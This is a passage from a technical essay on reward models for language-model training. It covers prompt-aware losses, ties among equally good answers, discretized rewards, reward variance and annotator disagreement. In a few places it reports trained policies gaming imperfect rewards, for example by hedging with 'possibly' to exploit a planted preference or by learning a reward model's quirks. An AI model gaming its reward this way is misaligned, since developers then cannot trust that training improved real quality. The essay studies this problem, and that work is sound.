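Somebody then has to decide which prompts are open-ended and which are closed. In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Song and colleagues suggest using human annotators, a language model as judge, or the diversity of the responses, and they also discuss prompts that mix the two types. Diversity is the easiest signal to obtain but probably the least reliable, because it depends on the model that wrote the responses. The story prompt would look closed if a model told nearly the same story about a friend every time, and the capital question would look open-ended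 if a weak model guessed a new city on each attempt.

A more basic difficulty is that whoever supplies the label already knows what the spread of the reward is supposed to show. The loss copies that label into the scores without using any human judgement of the responses. A developer who needs the label later could store it with the prompt.

Song and colleagues tested the remedy on a task where they knew the true reward, the number of words in a response. They took questions with long answers and cut each answer to eight different lengths. For prompts they labeled open-ended, the lengths were spread fairly evenly from 10 to 80 words. For the others, most responses had about 30 or about 60 words. They assigned the types at random and added a sentence to each prompt stating its type. They then trained DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model, as the reward model on 8,192 questions and held back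 16 for testing. With one loss for all prompts, the rewards for the two types became more alike during training. With the prompt-aware loss, they stayed much more distinct.

Random assignment makes this a clean test of whether a network can learn two reward shapes when the prompt indicates which to use, and the result shows that it can. But the experiment doesn't show that the method recovers the true rewards. The reward model received only rankings, which are identical for lengths of 10 to 80 words and for lengths bunched at 30 and 60. The two shapes it learned came from the two functions, and they resembled the word counts because the researchers had matched the functions to the word counts beforehand. If three of the eight responses had been short and five long, U(x) = x would still have put four rewards at 1 and four at 0.

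### Complete rankings

The collapse depends heavily on a full ranking with no ties. Suppose four answers to the capital question are "Wellington", "Auckland", "Sydney" and "Paris". If raters must rank all four, they might put Auckland second because it is in the right country. The loss meant for closed prompts then gives both Wellington and Auckland a reward of 1, even though Auckland is wrong.

If the raters now call the three wrong answers equally bad, and we drop the ties from training, only the three pairs that include Wellington remain. Every increasing U then gives the same solution, 1 for Wellington and 0 for each of the others, which is the result we want. No one has to label the prompt as closed, because the pattern of wins and ties already contains that information, which a ranking without ties would discard.

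Many reward models learn from separate pairs instead of rankings, and for them the theory has a different consequence. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 300 pairs for each of up to 1,000 prompts, with no response in more than one pair. If a network fitted such data perfectly with rewards between 0 and 1, each winner would get 1 and each loser 0, for any increasing U. Rewards for stories would then fall into the two clumps that Song and colleagues want for closed questions. The prompt-aware loss wouldn't prevent this, because its two functions would lead to the same rewards.

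### Perfect fit and bounded scores

Developers mostly try to avoid a perfect fit. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models saw the same data a second time, which it attributes to memorisation. Its developers used the roughly four million samples in the first training stage only once. In *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the developers also stopped after one pass to prevent overfitting, and Aouad and colleagues did the same. A network that sees each comparison once has little chance to give every response its own ideal reward, so it has to score responses by features they share with others, and these features can differ between a story and a fact.

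The 2025 revision partly answers this objection by proving that if the sum is close to its best possible value, the rewards are also close to the common pattern. How much the rewards can still vary depends on how close the sum is. For four responses and U(x) = log x, the best sum averages −0.67 per pair. The rewards (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0.85, 0.15, 0) are quite different, yet both fall short of it by less than 0.08 per pair. So early in training, reward patterns can still differ considerably between prompts.

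Soft labels also hinder collapse. *Command A* sets the target probability to 0.5 for tied pairs in its best data and to 0.999 for the most trusted preferences. By the log-odds formula, the ideal reward gap is zero for a tie and about 6.9 for a trusted preference. The ideal gaps therefore depend on the labels and can vary from prompt to prompt, even if the network fits every label exactly.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 is also unusual. The standard Bradley-Terry reward model has unbounded scores (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so hard, consistent labels keep pushing them apart. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this drift as a common failure and adds a penalty to stop it.

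Removing the limit on rewards still doesn't make their pattern depend on the prompt. With the Bradley-Terry loss and four fully ranked responses, the best rewards between 0 and 1 are (1, 1, 0, 0), because the function is nearly straight over such a short range. If rewards may run from 0 to 5, the best choice is about (5, 3.4, 1.6, 0), which has almost the same proportions as the −1/x pattern. As the range widens further, the steps become equal. With a perfect fit, the range that developers allow therefore determines whether every prompt gets the pattern meant for capitals or the one meant for stories. This seems to me more troubling for ordinary training than the fixed-range result, because nobody choosing a range of scores thinks they are also deciding how stories will be scored.

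### Evidence from trained reward models

Song and colleagues' revision includes one test on real preferences. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open language model, as a reward model for ten passes over 128 prompts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, with five responses to each. That makes at most 1,280 pairs for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the conditions are close to those of the theorem. The test is therefore relevant to reward models that memorise their data, and much less so to one that sees each of several hundred thousand comparisons once.

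*Sample, Don't Search* (2025), a paper on choosing among a model's answers, found that the scores for individual prompts consistently formed two clusters under all three reward models it used. The published plots show 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems. The paper tentatively attributes the clusters to the Bradley-Terry loss, which pulls the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. That may be right, but answers to mathematics problems are either correct or incorrect, so a good reward model would also produce two clusters. Plotting the scores for a hundred story prompts in the same way would help to decide between these explanations.

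In other papers, the shapes of the score distributions vary. *InfAlign* (2024) plots scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the curves differ from prompt to prompt. *BEACON* (2025), which uses a Nemotron reward model, shows roughly bell-shaped scores for some questions and, for at least one, mostly high scores with a few much lower ones. These plots would be evidence against complete collapse if they showed training responses, but they show new responses, which the theorem doesn't cover. The variation between prompts also doesn't establish that the shapes correspond to how open-ended the prompts are.

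### Strength of preference, pair by pair

Song and colleagues are still right that rankings omit the size of differences, but later work supplies that information without sorting prompts into types. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies each pair's loss by the preference strength that annotators reported, so a strong preference can count three times as much as a slight one. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) learns a scaling factor for each pair during training. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), which focuses on subjective tasks, also argues against treating all pairs alike and adapts the margin between responses.

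Weights of this kind prevent the collapse even when the fit is perfect. If one of four responses is far better than the rest, which are nearly equal, we can count the three pairs that include it three times each and the other three pairs once. With U(x) = log x, the optimal rewards then change from (1, 0.72, 0.28, 0) to about (1, 0.45, 0.15, 0). This widens the gap between the top two responses from 0.28 to about 0.55 without anyone having to decide whether the prompt was open-ended.

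### Whether the shapes are right

Even if a loss produced the desired reward distributions perfectly, we would still need a reason to want them. Song and colleagues appeal to intuition about the capital and the story. Their intuition is sound for those two prompts, but it concerns whether quality is a matter of degree, which is separate from whether a prompt has many good answers. "Name a prime number below 20" has eight good answers, yet every answer is either right or wrong, so its rewards should be high or low. A request to translate a legal clause may have very few good answers but many degrees of failure.

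Even if stories vary in quality by degrees, that wouldn't justify spreading their rewards evenly, because the distribution of quality depends on who wrote them. Eight stories by a skilled novelist might all be excellent, and eight by a poor language model might all be dull, but the −1/x loss would give both sets the same evenly spread rewards, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. Under the opposing ideal, that equally good answers should get equal rewards, the novelist's eight stories would get similar rewards.

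Song and colleagues class the question about the best cuisine in the world with story writing, but the cuisine question is contested. If half the raters rank Italian food above Thai and half do the reverse, no set of rewards fits both rankings, and the Bradley-Terry model scores the two cuisines equally, as it did the answers about meat. The rewards spread evenly only if the developers ask one person, or keep one ranking and discard the rest. The range from 1 to 0 would then record one rater's taste in food, but it would look the same as the range for eight stories whose order everybody accepts.

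## The case for equal rewards among equally good answers

If equally good answers should get equal rewards, as with the novelist's eight excellent stories, a reward for story prompts would show a wide gap between good stories and bad ones, and hardly any gap among the good ones, however many there are. (How often the trained policy then gives each good answer depends on the reference model as well.)

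### A benchmark with ties

Most benchmarks for reward models assume that each prompt has one best response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a test without that assumption. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, each worth a sixth of the final score. In five domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response among four. The sixth, Ties, has 102 prompts that the researchers wrote with some help from AI models. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones.

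The scoring of Ties has two parts. The reward model must score every valid answer above every invalid one. The gap between the lowest valid score and the highest invalid score must also be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest valid scores. Suppose a reward model gives the valid answers "red" and "green" 5 and 4, and the invalid answer "brown" 1. The valid answers are 1 apart and "brown" is 3 below "green", so the model passes both parts. If "green" drops to 2.5, the order is still correct, but the valid answers are now 2.5 apart and "brown" is only 1.5 below "green", so the model fails the second part.

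Malik and colleagues argue that training should push a policy more strongly towards a correct answer than towards whichever correct answer the reward model scores highest, because the second push only makes the policy's answers less varied. Their rule therefore allows the reward model to score some correct answers higher than others, provided that these differences are small compared with the difference between right and wrong answers.

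The rule is stricter for prompts with more valid answers. When a prompt has only one, there is no gap among valid answers, so the second part of the rule adds nothing to the first. If the scores of valid answers follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 2.4 times as large for seven answers as for two. A reward model whose scores scatter equally on every prompt will therefore fail more often on prompts with more valid answers.

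Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores on Ties ranged from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which *Rufus-Air* used, scored 72.9. A reward model's score depends heavily on the language model it is built on. With the same preference data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 76.4, while one built on the same model before instruction training scored 54.1.

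It is less clear that a good score on Ties is useful. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on standard tasks, mostly in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Scores on Ties predicted success on these tasks less well than the benchmark's average did. Malik and colleagues say that none of the tasks directly calls for the skill Ties measures. That is a fair point, but the skill's value still has to be shown some other way.

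### Ranking well and still separating equals

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, ask for more than a small gap. They assume that each response has a true utility u, which is a whole number, so that the responses to a prompt fall into classes of equal worth. They then measure a reward model by two probabilities:

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b) )

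specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b) )

Two responses tie if their rewards differ by no more than a tolerance ε. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses tie, and a reward model that lacks it is oversensitive.

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", with six of that year's champions and two players who won nothing there as candidate answers. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion. It gave −1.7 to Barbora Strýcová and −8.2 to Hsieh Su-wei, although they won their title together. If the difference between two scores is read as log-odds, this gap of 6.5 implies that people would prefer Strýcová's name about 665 times for every time they preferred Hsieh's. The men's doubles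 champions, Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah, got −15.4 and −19.3. Farah scored below Jack Sock, a wrong answer, who got −18.8. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% on this prompt and a specificity of 25%. For ArmoRM, another public reward model, the figures are 58% and 19% at a tolerance suited to its much smaller scores.

Skywork V1 makes a plain mistake about Farah, but a reward model could be oversensitive without making any such mistake. Suppose that

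r(x, y) = s · u(x, y) + d + η(x, y),

where s is the size of one step in utility, d is a constant for the prompt, and η is an error smaller than s/2 in either direction. A better response is at least one whole step ahead, and two errors together can't cancel a whole step, so the reward model always puts the better response first. Two equally good responses differ only in their errors, which almost never match exactly. At zero tolerance, the discriminative ability is therefore perfect and the specificity is zero.

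Raising the tolerance ε above zero increases specificity but reduces discriminative ability between neighbouring classes. Viswanathan and colleagues show that if the errors are spread evenly over their range and ε is in units of one step, specificity is ε(2 − ε) and discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore gives 19% specificity and 99.5% discriminative ability. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. With only two classes, a single cut halfway between them, with a reward of 1 above it and 0 below, scores 100% on both measures.

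The error η is a fixed function of the response, although it looks like random noise in these formulas. It might, for example, be slightly higher for long or cheerful answers. A policy can learn to produce whatever raises it, which is why Viswanathan and colleagues consider oversensitivity worse than noise that averages out.

### Turning scores into steps

In practice nobody knows where the classes begin and end, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the boundaries using dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network. They score each response four times, with each unit having a 2% chance of being off, and use the standard deviation of the four scores to measure how uncertain the score is. They then use the scores and standard deviations to calculate, for each pair of responses, the probability that the true rewards lie within some distance Δ of each other. They group responses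 only if this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in the group. The groups then receive whole-number rewards in order of their average score.

The researchers chose Δ and the threshold for each reward model using 13 prompts they had written and classified by hand. For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 points. The method can only merge neighbours, so it cannot correct a wrong order. Farah and Sock, half a point apart, would almost certainly share a group, and the policy would get the same reward for a wrong name as for a right one.

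On Ties, grouping with a tolerance of a tenth of each prompt's score spread changed the results for four reward models as follows.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability (%) | Specificity (%) | RewardBench 2's own score for Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
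| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The first two columns support the researchers' main complaint. Before grouping, all four models nearly always put a valid answer above an invalid one, yet they separated equally good answers more than half the time. Grouping raised specificity for every model, and the average of the two measures rose too. The size of the gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain because the same setting brought specificity to only 43.6% in a separate test of the number of dropout passes.

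The last column, by contrast, shows a large fall. RewardBench 2 gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of prompts on which every valid answer beats every invalid one. A prompt fails this test if even one right answer is merged with a wrong one, and for Skywork V1 the share fell from 99.0% to 74.5%. Viswanathan and colleagues may be right that the official score forgives too much oversensitivity, but someone who cares most about never rewarding a wrong answer would keep the raw scores.

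They also tried a cruder cut at the median, which gives the upper half of the responses a reward of 1 and the lower half a reward of 0. Song and colleagues wanted this two-clump pattern for closed questions. Discriminative ability fell to between 66% and 68% for all four models, because the valid answers to a prompt seldom make up exactly half of the list.

### What happened in training

To test whether oversensitivity does harm, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. They took prompts with instructions that a program can check and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, write responses. In most of the training pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't, and both had the same tone. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one was the one that hedged with words like "possibly"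 and "maybe".

Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions, then worse. When 20% of the pairs were about hedging, these policies hedged more and more. By step 112, one of them was attaching "possibly" to nearly every clause of its answer to a riddle. The policy trained on grouped rewards settled on a sensible answer by step 64 and kept it. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

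The researchers then trained the same language model with GRPO against the four public reward models, using two strengths of the KL penalty and three random seeds for each combination. Half of the 60,000 prompts had checkable answers, and the other half came from real conversations with chatbots. They compared raw and grouped rewards on IFEval (precise instructions), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (harder mathematics), making 24 comparisons in all. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and in the other 14 the results were within one standard deviation of each other. Grouping made training about 15% slower.

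Some results counted as "no difference" had large gaps in average score. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average on MATH fell from 51.6 to 33.4 under grouping, because one of the three runs learned to answer the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The same fault affected some runs with raw rewards, so grouping may not be the cause, but three runs are too few to tell. Some of the gains from grouping were only smaller losses from the model's starting score. The model scored 47.2 on MATH before this training, and with GRM and the weaker penalty it ended at 39.5 with raw rewards and 45.9 with grouped ones.

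All three tests have answers that a program can mark. They show that grouping can protect a policy's ability to answer correctly, but the study did not measure whether the policy's stories became better or more varied.

### Flat rewards and slow learning

An argument about optimisation seems to count against equal rewards. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything a policy is likely to write, the policy learns very slowly, even when the scores rank the answers perfectly.

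The reason is easiest to see for a policy that has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response and turns the logits into probabilities in the usual way. Raising the logit of response y changes the expected reward at the rate

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)),

where r̄(x) is the average reward of the policy's responses. If y is a likely response, its reward is close to the average and the second factor is small. If its reward is far from the average, the response must be rare, and the first factor is small. The squares of these rates, added up over all responses, can't exceed the response spread, because π(y|x)² is never larger than π(y|x). So when the response spread is close to zero, no adjustment improves the expected reward by much, and the training signal nearly vanishes.

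Razin and colleagues extend this to language models, whose parameters affect many responses at once, and prove that the signal cannot recover quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the response spread to the power −1/3, where the spread is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. Dividing the spread by a thousand makes this minimum time ten times as long. Even a perfectly accurate reward can have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and compressing them into a tiny range leaves that order unchanged.

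Razin and colleagues did roughly that in their main experiment, using ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, and these agreed with it on 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. Once all rewards were on one scale, the five models' response spread ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's exact order but compressed the gaps, which reduced the spread from ArmoRM's 0.26 to 0.11. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against each of the six and against ArmoRM itself.

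The sixth model, with perfect accuracy, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. For about the first two epochs, even training on ArmoRM itself raised the true reward less than training on one of its imperfect copies. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with response spread and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These figures are rough because there were so few reward models, and Razin and colleagues add that the advantage can reverse. In longer training against an imperfect reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

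Viswanathan and colleagues accept that a policy needs variance to learn from, but reply that the variance should be between answers of different worth, because a policy that learns from variance between equally good answers learns the reward model's quirks. Razin and colleagues' measure counts both kinds. If a policy answered the Wimbledon prompt with each of the eight names equally often, only about 18% of the variance in ArmoRM's scores would separate the champions from the two wrong answers. The other 82% would lie among the champions or among the wrong answers.

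Their experiment can't show which of the two views is right. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth, so every difference between scores counted as real, including any between equally good responses. A policy that learned to exploit ArmoRM's quirks would have counted as an improvement.

GRPO complicates the argument further because, after subtracting the group's average from each score, it commonly divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four stories with scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 then produce the same training signal as four with scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This reduces the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe, but it also means that nearly equal rewards do little to help treat good stories alike. The signal disappears only when the rewards are exactly equal, and grouping the stories makes them so.

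In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from this problem but propose the opposite remedy, which is to look harder for differences between results. They train systems that plan trips and write research reports, with a language model as judge. As the policy improves, the scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. When the judge scored the same results repeatedly, its scores for a single result varied about as much as its scores for different results. The researchers instead have the judge compare two results at a time, in both orders, and use a knockout tournament to turn the outcomes into a ranking. They report large gains over ordinary GRPO on travel planning, research and writing.

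Both groups agree that noise obscures small differences between answers, but they disagree about whether those differences are real. Two travel plans with the same score may well differ in worth, because a closer look would show that one includes a connection the traveller will miss. Hsieh and Strýcová are equally good answers however closely they are examined. The tournament would still rank one above the other, because it uses average scores to break ties between answers knocked out in the same round.

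### When two answers are equal

Viswanathan and colleagues defend whole-number utilities by arguing that people can perceive only differences above a certain size. That is true, but it doesn't follow that answers fall into distinct classes. If twenty copies of a story each have one more clumsy sentence than the last, readers can't tell any copy from the next, yet they easily tell the first from the twentieth. Any line between "good" and "less good" will therefore separate two copies that readers can't tell apart.

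Their method has the same problem. Suppose that three stories score 0, 6 and 12, that Δ is 10, and that dropout shows that the scores are steady. The middle story is close enough to join either of the others, but all three cannot share a group. It ends up level with one neighbour and a full step from the other, though its score is equally close to both. The steps also obscure the size of large differences. Scores of 0, 12 and 100 become 0, 1 and 2, which is the same loss of information that Song and colleagues criticised in rankings.

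Somebody then has to decide which answers are equal. A reference book can settle this for the rainbow and Wimbledon questions, though one could argue that a person who asks for "a winner" of Wimbledon would rather hear the name of a singles champion. Malik and colleagues deliberately kept to such cases to avoid prescribing subjective preferences. No reference book can settle whether two poems are equally good. Readers may be unable to choose between them because the poems are equally good, or because one is witty, the other is moving, and there is no common measure. A test from the philosophy of value distinguishes these two explanations. If the poems were exactly equal, replacing one weak word in the first should make it the better poem. Many readers who couldn't choose before still won't be able to, which suggests that the poems weren't exactly equal.

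A developer might reasonably give the two poems the same reward anyway, on the grounds that nobody has a reliable reason to prefer either. That is a weaker claim than saying the poems are equally good, and a better judge could overturn it.

The hardest question is how to treat taste. Viswanathan and colleagues regard a consistent preference among equally useful answers as an artefact of personal context, subjective interpretation or harmful bias, but these sources deserve different treatment. A reward should ignore a bias against foreign names. Readers' enjoyment, however, is a large part of what makes a story good, and a reward with all taste removed could measure little in fiction beyond spelling and relevance. In the hedging experiment, the researchers knew that the secondary preference was spurious because they had planted it. If those pairs had instead reflected a liking for vivid detail,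 grouping would presumably have dampened that too.

The looser rule in Ties lets the reward reflect taste, as long as taste counts for less than the difference between a good answer and a bad one. That seems the more sensible rule for stories. It works less well late in training, when all the stories in a GRPO group are good. Their rewards then differ only by taste, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those small differences count as much as differences in quality did earlier.

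## The case for small reward gaps where people disagree

If equally good answers should get equal rewards, perhaps two answers should also get equal rewards when people are divided over which is better. An ordinary reward model should produce this result without any change to its training, because the gap between two rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other, which is zero when people split evenly.

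*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) uses a collection of human judgements of summaries. In one comparison, 22 people chose between two summaries of a post about planning a road trip across the United States, and each summary got 11 votes. In another, the post was about dating a married man, and all 22 people chose the same summary. Ideally, the reward gap would be zero for the first pair and infinite for the second. On this view, small gaps would show which pairs people disagree about, and nobody would have to collect extra information.

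The argument has three premises: developers keep every rater's label, the model learns the proportion of people who vote each way, and an even split always means the same thing.

### Which labels reach the model

Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A for a certain type of pair. If three raters judge each pair and the majority decides the label, A wins 64.8% of the labels, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.41 to 0.61. For any split close to even, a majority of three multiplies the gap by about 1.5. An exactly even split still gives a gap of zero, because each response wins the majority equally often. So majority labels exaggerate a leaning but don't create one, provided the model sees many similar pairs and treats them alike. A model that memorises a single pair learns only which response won.

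How a developer handles ties matters at least as much. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 80 have no preference, 15 prefer A and 5 prefer B. With these ratings, a developer who drops the ties trains the model towards a 75% preference for A, a reward gap of 1.10. A developer who counts each tie as half a vote for each side trains it towards 55%, a gap of 0.20.

Other developers throw out disputed pairs. Gooding and Mansoor tested what this does by training four copies of a 13-billion-parameter reward model on 2,000 comparisons each. The four training sets were the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a range of agreement levels and a random sample. The copy trained on the full range predicted held-out judgements best, and the copy trained only on disputed pairs was clearly the worst. The choice of pairs also changed what the reward measured. Scores from the high-agreement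 copy correlated at 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the full-range copy. For relevance, the correlations were 0.51 for the high-agreement copy and 0.74 for the full-range copy. The experiment shows that disputed pairs are useful in a mixture, but it doesn't show that the model learned which pairs were disputed, because Gooding and Mansoor didn't report the size of the reward gaps.

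### Whether one number per response can fit the votes

Even with every label, a Bradley-Terry model can't always reproduce the votes. Suppose that 60 people in 100 rank the three responses about eating meat with the firm yes first, the survey of both positions second and the firm no last, while the other 40 rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 60 to 40, so every reward gap should be 0.41. But each response has a single reward, so the gaps add up. If the yes leads the survey by 0.41 and the survey leads the no by 0.41, the yes must lead the no by 0.81, which predicts a 69% preference instead of 60%. With equal data on all three pairs, the best fit predicts 57% for the two pairs that include the survey and 63% for the firm yes against the firm no. If the split is 90 to 10, it predicts 84% and 96%.

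These errors are modest, but more data won't remove them, because they come from the factions rather than noise. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the formula as only a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

A more practical obstacle is that most training pairs have few judgements, often just one, so the model has to predict from the text of two new responses how people would divide over them. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, but the best evidence on whether reward models can do it (below) is discouraging.

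### What an even split means

The third premise fails even for a perfect model. In the opening section's worked example, comparisons led to equal rewards for three stories that everyone liked equally and for three answers about meat that divided the raters. A larger model or more votes wouldn't change that, so we can't tell from a gap of zero whether raters are indifferent or polarised.

Votes can also split because a difference is hard to see. Gooding and Mansoor mostly read low agreement as a sign that the two summaries are close in quality. They cite the project that collected the votes, where researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when they compared a weaker model's summary with one written by a person. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that increase may be politeness,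 but it suggests that people can resolve most disagreements about summaries by talking. I doubt that talking would do the same for one pair in MultiPref, where the user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refuses while the other helps enthusiastically.

Comparisons with a worse response help a little. Suppose everyone rates two stories 4 out of 5 and a third story 3. Everyone then prefers the first two to the third, so their rewards rise well above the third's. However, a dull answer about meat that everyone rates 3 would still tie with both firm answers, as the survey did in the worked example. The scores for the two topics now differ, but anyone reading them would conclude that the firm answers about meat are mediocre.

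In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar and Jin (2024) distinguished two sources of disagreement: prompts that allow several correct answers, and responses that paraphrase each other. They found that reward models' predictions correlated only weakly with users' preferences in both cases. They then added synthetic judgements to existing data to estimate how much users would disagree about each pair of responses, and used the estimate as a margin in training. This brought the predictions closer to users' aggregate preferences. The estimate alone doesn't show whether a question is open-ended or contested, though, because two paraphrases can have the same estimated disagreement as two opposed opinions.

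### Gaps on agreed and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller gaps to pairs of responses that annotators disagree about. They trained two Bradley-Terry models on each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the base. One model learned from majority labels and the other from every annotator's label. For about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to whichever response it scored higher. This probability can't fall below 0.5, which corresponds to a gap of zero.

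| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

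On MultiPref, the majority-label model was as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every label made the model less confident about both kinds, but its confidence was still nearly the same on agreed pairs (0.669) and divided ones (0.663). HelpSteer2 supports the argument slightly more, because the all-label model's confidence fell from 0.718 on agreed pairs to 0.678 on divided ones. A model trained to predict the ratings scored the two responses 0.68 points apart on agreed pairs and 0.57 on divided ones. These reductions are small, given that people took opposite sides on the divided pairs.

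A probability of about 0.66 is plausible for a divided pair, since the observed proportion among four annotators is 0.5 if they split evenly and 0.75 if they split three to one. The all-label model errs mainly on the agreed pairs, where its confidence should be much higher. It seems to have learned to assign moderate probabilities whether or not annotators agree.

The test may be part of the problem. If 80% of all people would prefer A, a panel of four will be unanimous only 41% of the time, so equally contested pairs can land in the "agreed" and "diverged" rows by luck. Even an ideal model would then show less contrast between those rows than their names suggest. But this explanation is weaker for the last row, where annotators had strong preferences on both sides. Those pairs are the most likely to be divisive, and on MultiPref they got the largest gaps, though there were only 74 of them.

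The row for ties contradicts the theory in a different way. Indifference and an even division should both give 0.5, yet every model gave noticeably smaller gaps to ties than to divisive pairs. This is probably because tied responses resemble each other, while divisive ones differ in length, format or willingness to answer, and those features affect the score. A small gap in these models is therefore weak evidence that people are indifferent, and on MultiPref it is no evidence that they are divided. When Zhang and colleagues used small gaps to pick out divisive pairs, the results were slightly worse than chance.

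### Language models as judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models to compare responses in evaluation and training. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge a standard prompt that lets it pick a winner or declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1% of agreed pairs, 42.6% of ties and 73.8% of diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6%, 51.9% and 57.3%. When annotators had strong preferences on both sides, it picked a winner in 76.0% of pairs on MultiPref and 65.0% on HelpSteer2.

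Naming a winner can be correct, since a three-to-one vote has a winner. These percentages also don't measure how far ahead the judge put the winner. It is more worrying that the judge tended to favor the same side. When MultiPref's annotators split between a response that complied with a harmful-sounding prompt and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For requests with several possible meanings, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked what the user meant.

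Zhang and colleagues then examined 50 prompts they had identified as especially divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge rated the compliant responses higher every time. A model that refuses whenever people might object would therefore lose points on the prompts where people disagree about refusing.

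### Twenty-five raters for each response

Four votes give only a rough idea of how a population divides. If the population is evenly split, the standard error of the observed share is 25 percentage points with four raters and 10 points with 25 raters. For this reason, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) collected 25 judgements of every item. They drew 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, their collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For each prompt, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

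Jiang and colleagues checked how closely six leading reward models' scores tracked the average human rating. The correlation was substantially lower among responses of similar quality and among responses whose ratings varied most from person to person. Language models' own probabilities and the verdicts of language-model judges showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that all three measures are poorly calibrated where tastes differ.

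I think that reads too much into the correlations. If average human ratings have a standard deviation of σ and a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of e, the correlation between them is

σ / √(σ² + e²).

With σ and e both at 0.6, the correlation is 0.71. If the test includes only responses of similar quality, σ falls to 0.3 and the correlation drops to 0.45, although the model's errors are as large as before. Selecting responses that raters disagree about also lowers σ, because a response with ratings scattered from 1 to 5 has an average near 3. Some decline was therefore inevitable, and the published comparison doesn't separate it from any real weakness on contested responses.

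For pairs, the researchers measured disagreement as

1 − (larger camp + ½ · ties) / all raters.

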